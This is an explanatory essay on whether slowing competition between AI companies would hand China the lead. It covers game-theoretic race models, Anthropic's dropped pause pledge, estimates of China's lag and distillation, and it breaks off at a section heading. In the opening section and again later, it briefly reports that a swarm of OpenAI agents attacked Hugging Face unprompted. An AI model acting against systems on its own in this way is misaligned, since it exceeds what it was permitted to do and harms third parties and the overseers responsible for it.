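# Policies that slow competition between AI companies, and whether a rival nation would gain from them

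## The race between companies, the race between nations, and the objection that links them

AI companies compete to build and sell the most capable models, and governments compete for the economic and military advantages those models may bring. Most proposals for making AI development safer would slow the companies at some stage, through safety rules, liability, disclosure duties, delayed releases or agreements among the companies themselves. Opponents object that a country that slows its own companies lets a rival nation take the lead. This objection is most common in the United States, where the rival they mean is China.

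One exchange in September 2026 contains most of the dispute. On Saturday the 12th, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems now did enough of the work of building their successors to have sped up progress sharply since the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. On Monday, President Trump answered on Truth Social: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026), he added that the United States leads China and will continue to do so, and that only China is happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

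Amodei worried mainly about competition between companies. He wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers more acute. Trump's answer instead addressed competition between countries.

### Two races

The commercial race is the competition between AI companies to attract customers, capital and staff, and to release models first. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Their positions change quickly. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe laboratories that trade places on the leaderboards every month.

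In the interstate race, governments compete for the economic, military and political advantages of AI, though companies do most of the building. This race plays out over years. For instance, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei thinks that tighter chip controls and better security at AI companies could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

A change in one race does not necessarily affect the other. When Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, the American position relative to China does not change. If every American developer slowed by the same amount, none would lose its place among the others, but Chinese developers who kept their pace would gain on all of them. The objection is awkward because it applies to this equal slowdown, which is what people who worry about the commercial race usually want.

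The races do overlap in the market for models. Kumari cites a *Fortune* report that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, and that DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens have been experimenting with Chinese models. An American company that slows down may therefore lose customers to a Chinese one well before anybody could detect a shift in national power. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports the investor Michael Burry's cynical view that the leading companies would like everyone to slow down because competition is catching up with them. He may be right about the motive, but that wouldn't settle whether a slowdown helps China.

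A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains such models. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. *Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. *Pacing* means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it. A *release delay* holds a finished model back from the public while research continues.

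The *lead* is how many months the rival's best models are behind the leader's, and it depends on what one measures. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead by the second measure, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

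### The rival-wins objection

Three people close to American policy have pressed the objection hardest: Trump, his Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. None of them has set it out as a formal argument. Put together from their remarks and those of their allies, and made as strong as it can be, it has four premises:

- The lead is short: American models are ahead by months, so a slowdown of some months could use the lead up.
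- A lead in models matters to national power.
- Domestic rules slow domestic firms.
- The rival does not slow when the leader does.

If all four hold, a government that slows its own companies gives up something of national importance and gets little safety in return, because the dangerous systems are still built, a little later and in another country. The argument does not depend on AI being safe. Someone entirely convinced by Amodei's warnings could still accept it, and might accept it more readily, reasoning that a dangerous technology is worse in an adversary's hands.

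"There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," Bessent said on 8 September (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). He also said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Sacks told CBS News that if the United States paused all development, the Chinese "will race ahead" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*). Arbel and Tokson quote Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Politicians in both parties fear a Chinese lead. Arbel and Tokson also quote the Democrat Chuck Schumer, who warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically too.

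People who raise this objection aren't always consistent. In another post that month, Trump wrote that the United States leads every other country "by a lot" (Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*), and a country that far ahead could give up some of its lead and stay ahead. He would presumably answer that the lead is large because nobody has slowed the companies down.

The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and pace themselves if their unreleased models are that dangerous, and that he objected only to making regulation a condition of doing so. This position is stranger, because a slowdown that hands China the lead does so whether the companies choose it or a law requires it. The charitable reading is that Sacks distinguishes a halt to all development, which would let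 China catch up, from trading "some raw power for reliability and predictability," which customers want after the Hugging Face attack. On that account, some restraint doesn't set a company back in the commercial race, so the objection about China can't apply equally to every measure that makes a developer more careful.

### Who rejects which premise

Amodei accepts most of the objection. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and he wants Washington to keep restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He also accepts that the American lead limits how far American companies can slow down together. Kumari reports him arguing that if they slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and create a significant national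 security risk. His claim that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead therefore depends on how accurately he has estimated its size and how much export controls can extend it.

Others, such as Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argue that pacing need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. He cites the recent Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, revenues and benchmark scores. These are evidence of who is ahead today, but weak evidence of how fast China is catching up, which matters just as much to anyone planning to slow down.

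The broadest attack comes from Arbel and Tokson, who deny that a race exists in the sense the objection depends on. They argue that military competition has no finish line, because weapons developed in one country have historically spread to others with the means to build them. A temporary advantage becomes permanent only if its owner uses it to conquer or disable the rival, which they call a geopolitical catastrophe. In the economic competition, they see few of the network effects (a product gaining value as more people use it) that let a first mover keep a market, and users switch between models according to cost and convenience.

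Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which spends more computation on a question before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when the leader speeds up, it often speeds up the follower too.

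They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on industrial capacity and know-how that isn't written down. The only way they see that an AI lead might last is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems and an early advantage compounds. They doubt this will happen, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and electricity and hardware will probably become the bottleneck. But they were writing in May 2026, and by September Amodei was reporting that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry. If he is right, a lead of a few months may matter more than it used to. When two developers are four months apart on the same exponential curve, the gap between their systems' capabilities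 keeps growing even if they stay four months apart.

Even then, people who raise the objection tend to claim more than their premises support. Bessent warned that China would "pull away" from the United States, but on the objection's own terms, a modest slowdown risks China catching up or getting a few months ahead. The claim that China would then pull away needs a further argument, probably one about recursive self-improvement, and his reported remarks do not include one.

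A third law professor accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation does not serve it. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions behind this belief: that moving faster yields a lasting lead, that regulation holds innovation back by a prohibitive amount, and that racing without safeguards makes the nation more secure on balance. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Against the third, he argues that a country without safety oversight exposes itself to cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and eventually systems that nobody controls, whichever nation is ahead.

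Abiri's argument is weakest where he disputes that rules slow firms. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets, but he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that such regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This gives some reason to think that a duty to publish a safety plan would do little harm to competitiveness, but hardly any reason to think the same of pacing, which is meant to slow frontier research. Altman, who supports pacing, said that safety cases and monitoring are costly and will slow development.

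Both sides cite the shrinking gap between American and Chinese developers. Bessent's camp treats a short lead as a reason never to slow down, while Abiri and Arbel and Tokson treat it as a reason not to sacrifice much for a lead that will disappear anyway. The disagreement depends largely on why the gap is small. If Chinese developers close it by their own efforts, an American slowdown shortens the lead by the full length of the slowdown. If they close it largely by copying American developers, the slowdown also slows them, and the lead shrinks by less.

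The remaining premise, that the rival does not slow, combines two claims. The first is that Beijing will not agree to slow down, and the public record so far mostly supports it. China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* dismissed it as a plan to contain China (The Korea Times reported both). In November 2026 Bessent described a dialogue in which the two governments would share practices for testing models and communicate about serious incidents, without any commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Opinion in China is less uniform than the official replies suggest. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) find scepticism rather than rejection among Chinese technology and policy specialists,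 much like the reaction in the United States.

The other claim is that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American developers slowed down. No diplomatic statement can establish that, and Bessent has given a reason to doubt it. He told a House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. If that is true, part of China's speed comes from American releases.

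### Four questions for any measure

The objection is usually made against "slowing down" in general, but the policies under that heading differ too much for a general answer. Four questions help distinguish them. The objection doesn't apply to a measure that leaves the lead intact, even if Bessent is right about the stakes, so none of the questions is about whether a lead is worth having.

- Whom does it bind? A requirement on everyone who sells into the American market reaches a Chinese seller too, while an agreement among American laboratories reaches only its members.
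- Which activity does it slow? A company can hold back the sale of a model and still use that model internally, at full speed, to develop the next one.
- How much of the lead does it spend? The answer should be in months, on a stated measure. For paperwork done alongside a training run it may be close to zero.
- What does it change in what the rival can copy? A model that outsiders cannot query gives a follower no outputs to distill, whereas a duty to publish technical methods would help the follower along.

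## Why competing companies cut safety work, and what a rule for all of them changes

Some people object to rules on AI companies because they worry the rules will slow the companies too much and let a rival nation win. Researchers who study the commercial race are concerned that competition makes companies do less safety work than the companies themselves would like.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the basic reasoning. Testing a model, studying how people might misuse it and delaying its release until it is ready all take time and money that a company could use to reach the market sooner. If being first brings customers and scarce staff, a company that cuts this work gains an advantage over its competitors, who can catch up by cutting it too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their products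 are more dangerous. Economists call this a collective-action problem, because every company would have preferred that nobody cut safety work, but none could bring that about just by keeping up its own.

The argument that competing companies will cut safety work assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since companies that enter a market late can use the leader's research and often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers penalize drug companies for their failures, and that these pressures are weaker in AI.

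### A model of the race

The best-known formal model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

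A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins implies an *e* close to 1.

In the simplest case, every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. To win, the runner-up must set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1. With *e* = 1 and a lead of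 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

In this model, a careful team uses its lead to take precautions. This supports part of the objection that a rival nation would win, since a country with no lead has little room for caution. It also counts against simply preserving a lead, because a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses it for precautions.

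Armstrong and colleagues solve two other cases. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same ceiling. Setting μ = 2 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
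|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between the teams makes the race more dangerous, and in this case so does having more teams. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

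Surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their capabilities. A team that knows nothing has to pick one safety level for every race it might be in, including races it would win or lose by a wide margin, where cutting safety adds risk without changing who wins. When two teams know they are level, a small cut in safety decides the race, so both keep cutting. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks, but they win only when all the teams are weak. Adding teams can therefore make this case safer. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

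Teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they later see, so it doesn't follow that AI companies should hide their progress from one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing isn't stable, and the leader waits for safety to catch up (pacing) without any government telling it to. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and the firms could end up doing either.

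Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that sees its rival's position learns how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can do the same, and the prospect of that response deters both from speeding up. Their model has only two firms, but it looks closer to the industry because AI companies watch one another's releases month after month. It also provides a reason for disclosure laws that the older model does not.

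### A penalty that falls on everyone

A small example shows how a rule changes the incentive to cut testing short. Companies A and B share a market worth 12 (in billions of dollars, say), and each can test its models fully or cut testing short. If both do the same, they split the market evenly and earn 6 each. If only one cuts testing, it releases first and takes 3 from the other. Each company that cuts testing also raises the chance of a serious accident that would set back the whole industry, which reduces both companies' expected profits by 2. The left-hand number in each cell is A's profit.

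| No rule | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| A cuts | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B tests, company A earns 7 by cutting and 6 by testing. If B cuts, A earns 2 by cutting and 1 by testing. A therefore earns 1 more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 6 each if both had tested.

Now suppose a government fines any company that cuts testing, and the fine costs 2.

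| Penalty of 2 | B tests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A cuts | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company now does better by 1 if it tests, whatever the other company does. Both test, nobody pays the fine, and each earns 6. The expected penalty only has to exceed the private gain from cutting tests, which is 1 (3 in sales less 2 in expected losses), and it can be smaller than the harm an accident would do. If regulators catch half of the offenders, the fine must therefore be more than 2. Since both companies test, neither loses sales to the other, so a company might welcome a legal duty that it would never take on alone.

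In Askell and colleagues' terms, the fine reduces the advantage of being careless while others are careful. They list four other things that help: trust that others will cooperate, a larger shared gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, and a larger shared loss when everyone is careless.

The example assumes that careless development leaves both companies worse off, but in some races it doesn't. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can follow safety procedures or ignore them. Ignoring them makes a developer faster by a factor *s* (here a speed, not a safety level) but exposes it to a setback that wipes out its gains. In a short race, developers as a group do better by being careful when the probability of that setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, but they become careful without a rule only when it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).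 If carelessness makes a developer 50 per cent faster, those thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. A rule makes the group better off when the probability is between them. Above 0.78 developers are careful anyway, and below 0.33 a rule makes the group worse off because the lost speed outweighs the setbacks avoided.

This is a good reason not to assume that every safety rule is an improvement, but Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. If harm to people outside the race is included, a rule becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk, perhaps a much lower one. Their later work considers gentler policies. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues find that punishing unsafe developers can reduce innovation through over-regulation, while rewarding safe ones can, in several scenarios,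 speed up development and keep it safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), developers can also signal their intentions to one another by committing to safe procedures.

A rule about testing leaves the reward for speed in place. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that divide their computing power among customers, safety and research. The labs race from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they compete without a rule, they put half of their computing power into research and finish in 18 months. If a rule set the same research share for all three, at the level that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

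Gan traces the gap to two causes. Each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, and each hopes to win the market by arriving first. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

Gan then raises the share of computing power that every lab must devote to safety from 5 per cent to 25. The labs respond by racing harder, raising research from 50 per cent to 75, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 54. If a common limit on research is added, it falls to 4. These levels mean little, because the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe is a scenario assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his calibration illustrative.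 The direction is more believable, because if safety work makes speed less dangerous, a company that wants to go fast has less reason to hold back. A testing rule may therefore improve safety less than it seems to, and also slow companies by less.

### A company outside the rule

Company C then enters the market from a country with no such rule. The market is now worth 18, so each company earns 6 if all three behave alike. A company that cuts testing takes 1.5 from each competitor that doesn't, and it still costs *every* company 2 in expected losses. Cutting is again worth 1 more than testing, whatever the others do.

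| | A and B, each | C |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, all three cut | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 2 on A and B only | 2.5 | 7 |
| Penalty of 2 on all three | 6 | 6 |

A and B still test, because the fine still outweighs the gain from cutting. C cuts testing and does better than either of them. It is a free rider, benefiting from the others' restraint without practising any. But A and B are better off than they were with no rule, because two of the three sources of accidents are gone.

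The rule benefits the country's two companies and makes the public safer, but it lowers the country's share of the market. The two companies had 12 of the 18 in sales before the rule, or two-thirds, and now have 9, or half. A government that cares about national position would count that as a loss, so on these numbers the objection that a rival nation would gain is correct.

The loss could grow if falling behind makes a company fall further behind. Suppose customers who leave never come back, so each careful competitor loses a further 3 when C releases early, and a competitor can avoid this loss by cutting safety work too. A and B would then each gain 4 by cutting. A fine of 2 would no longer deter them, and a fine large enough to do so would leave each with −0.5, which is worse than the 0 they had in the free-for-all. The companies would then want the rule gone as well. The strength of the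 objection therefore depends on how permanent a lost position is, and Arbel and Tokson disagree about that with people who expect AI to build its own successors.

Bringing C under the rule fixes the problem in both versions. In the simpler one, if C pays the same fine whenever it sells in the regulated market, it earns 5 if it cuts testing and 6 if it tests, so it tests and everyone earns 6 again. But a badly designed rule can create a company like C where there was none. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national regulation might lead countries to compete for them instead of making development safer.

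Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but he does measure the effect of restraint by a single company. If one of his three labs slows to the level the common rule would set, the other two cut their research only from 50 per cent of computing power to 35. This achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound all three. A rule that covered two of the labs would presumably reduce risk more than one lab slowing alone, though he doesn't work out that case.

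The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* suggests why a domestic rule can help even while a foreign rival stays outside it. A leader's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the nearest competitor that might overtake it and *e* is the enmity between them. Among American developers that lead is tiny if, as Arbel and Tokson observe, they trade places every month. If a rule stops them from undercutting one another, the nearest threat is a Chinese developer some months behind, and Δ grows. Enmity towards a foreign rival is also higher, which offsets part of the gain. But the domestic companies would have room for caution that they lacked while racing each other, and how much would depend on the size of the American lead.

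### Anthropic's pause pledge

Models like these are easy to build, so they need to be tested against how companies behave. Anthropic is the clearest case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety procedures.

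Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

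Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list on its own. It promises to stay in line with that list where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to judge the safety case of every relevant frontier developer, and for countries to harmonise their standards. Similarly, Company A in the two-firm table would test if B tested, and would want someone to require B to test.

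The rewrite fits the theory well, but outsiders can't easily tell whether competition was the real motive. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so by its own account it gave up the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do. A company that simply found the pledge expensive would have every reason to offer the same explanation.

A company can also drop a pledge to pause without cutting tests. Version 3.0 added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which the company aims to have outsiders review, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. A record of how long companies tested each model as competition increased would be better evidence. Anthropic's version log has one roughly similar figure, the interval between evaluations, which the company lengthened from three months to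 six in October 2024 after completing a round three days late. The company said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is plausible, but a longer interval is also convenient for a company in a hurry, so the change is weak evidence of whether competition reduced testing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. Those who lagged leaned more towards the unsafe option, and players adjusted to their opponent's last move. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. Companies with boards and lawyers may behave differently from players in an experiment, but the pattern suggests that a company falling behind a free rider would be more tempted to cut safety work than the constant gain of 1 in the three-company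 example implies.

### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work may save a company time or bring in money, although everything so far assumes that it takes time. Sacks, who objects to making anyone slow down, thinks customers want reliability after the attack on Hugging Face. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which the customers are firms that build products on another company's AI and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These firms will pay more for safer AI, so the provider invests in safety to charge more. Competition among them generally raises that investment, whereas competition among developers lowers it in most cases in *Racing to the Precipice*.

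Safety work can also prevent setbacks. A developer that has to withdraw a model and win back its customers may lose more time than the testing would have taken. Above the 0.78 threshold in Han and colleagues' short race, developers are careful for this reason alone. But this reason only motivates a company that expects a setback, and an overconfident company will skip tests that would have prevented one. Askell and colleagues point out that failures in these systems are hard to predict even for the people who build them.

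The argument that customers will pay for safety applies mainly to harms they would suffer themselves. A bank choosing a model will care whether it leaks account data, but has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a pathogen. Askell and colleagues add that buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and that a large enough disaster would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* is also purely theoretical. It assumes that all customers are alike and includes no data on what anyone has paid for a safer model.

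Companies have reason to do safety work without a rule when customers can see the benefit or when the company itself expects to suffer from a failure. That work need not slow the company down or reduce its country's lead. Companies have less reason to take precautions against rare disasters that would mostly harm people other than themselves and their customers, because the company bears the delay while others get most of the benefit.

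## How much of China's progress depends on American work

Researchers have often measured how far China is behind the United States in AI, but far fewer have tried to estimate how far behind it would be without American work to learn from.

### Measuring a lead in months

When people say that China is six months behind, they usually mean that its best model today performs about as well as the best American model did six months ago. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, and people quote it less often because it requires a forecast.

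A country's lead can be measured by how long ago it passed its rival's current score, or by how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current score. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady speed. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year on some index, the follower gains 10, and the follower is 5 points behind. The leader passed the follower's current score four months ago, but the follower needs six more months to reach the leader's. A government deciding how long its companies could stop improving needs the second figure, the time the rival would take to catch up at its present speed.

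Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Capabilities Index, using estimates of how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that topped several leaderboards and led some people to say China had caught up. Using a preliminary score on Epoch's index, scaling01 put K3's backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap was much longer. If Chinese models stayed on their trend, they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. On Moonshot's own steeper trend, the gap would be about 8.6 months.

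Both calculations use release dates, but companies can have a model well before they release it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. scaling01 would add perhaps one month for the more thorough safety testing in American labs. Both adjustments are informed guesses at best, because outsiders rarely learn when a company finished a model.

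The choice of tests matters even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking that gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, but these included no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. When Epoch tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below an OpenAI model seven months older. The blogger gleech suggests that Chinese models may also generalise less well to tasks they haven't seen.

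Governments and the press have also assessed China's progress. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a study of cyber capabilities by the UK's AI Security Institute, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* describes a joint American and British government assessment of Kimi K3. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited both Sacks's estimate and a Stanford report suggesting that China had largely erased the American advantage. The latest figures are from Hindustan Times in October and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in November.

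| Date | Source | Comparison | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, Capabilities Index | 7 on average |
| Since January 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, same index | 4 on average |
| June 2026 | Sacks, in Axios | No stated measure | 6 to 9 |
| July 2026 | UK institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
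| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| After July 2026 | US and UK governments, in CFR | Kimi K3, cyber tasks | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Researchers, in Hindustan Times | No single measure | 3 to 6 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

Most of these fall between four and seven months, and they don't show China catching up steadily. Chinese models gained ground in the first half of 2026 and seem to have lost some in the autumn. By November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one scored 47, though Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse.

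### What a follower gains from the leader

ChinaTalk uses the word "drafting" for everything Chinese developers gain by following American ones. In cycling, drafting means riding close behind another cyclist to meet less wind and so keep pace with far less effort.

Some of China's reliance on American work is unavoidable. Researchers read one another's papers and blog posts and share ideas in conversation. A follower also learns which approaches are worth trying, as DeepSeek did when OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if ChatGPT hadn't appeared.

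Labs that wait can also pay less for training material. American labs pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models. Sellers often offer the same material more widely some months later, at a much lower price. In ChinaTalk's example, a lab that waits and pays a tenth as much gets the same training result and can spend the savings elsewhere. Spies can also steal methods or models.

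Distillation gets most of the attention. In distillation, a follower trains its model on a finished model's answers, and on its reasoning too if it can get it. The follower can then skip much of the search that frontier developers do when they teach models new skills. Those developers rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways of solving a problem and training strengthens those that work. According to Hindustan Times, American firms use more than half of their computing resources for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. CNAS (2026) notes that a developer using distillation can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

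In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. It attributed about 13 million of those to MiniMax, which focused on coding by AI agents. In September Anthropic said that five firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, including 151 million collected by Alibaba.

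The number of messages doesn't measure how much a model improved by training on them, and Anthropic isn't neutral, since it wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But there is other evidence that distillation is common. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, and found that distilling American models had spread from academic experiments into industry, with Beijing's encouragement. But many of those projects train small models for factories, so they don't show how much the best Chinese models rely on distillation.

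Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the same case. They are right that it is common. Developers everywhere use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese labs, also objects that Americans accuse a whole country of what some of its labs do. These arguments about fairness have little bearing on America's lead, which depends on how much distillation helps Chinese labs.

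### From sixteen times the compute to thirteen months

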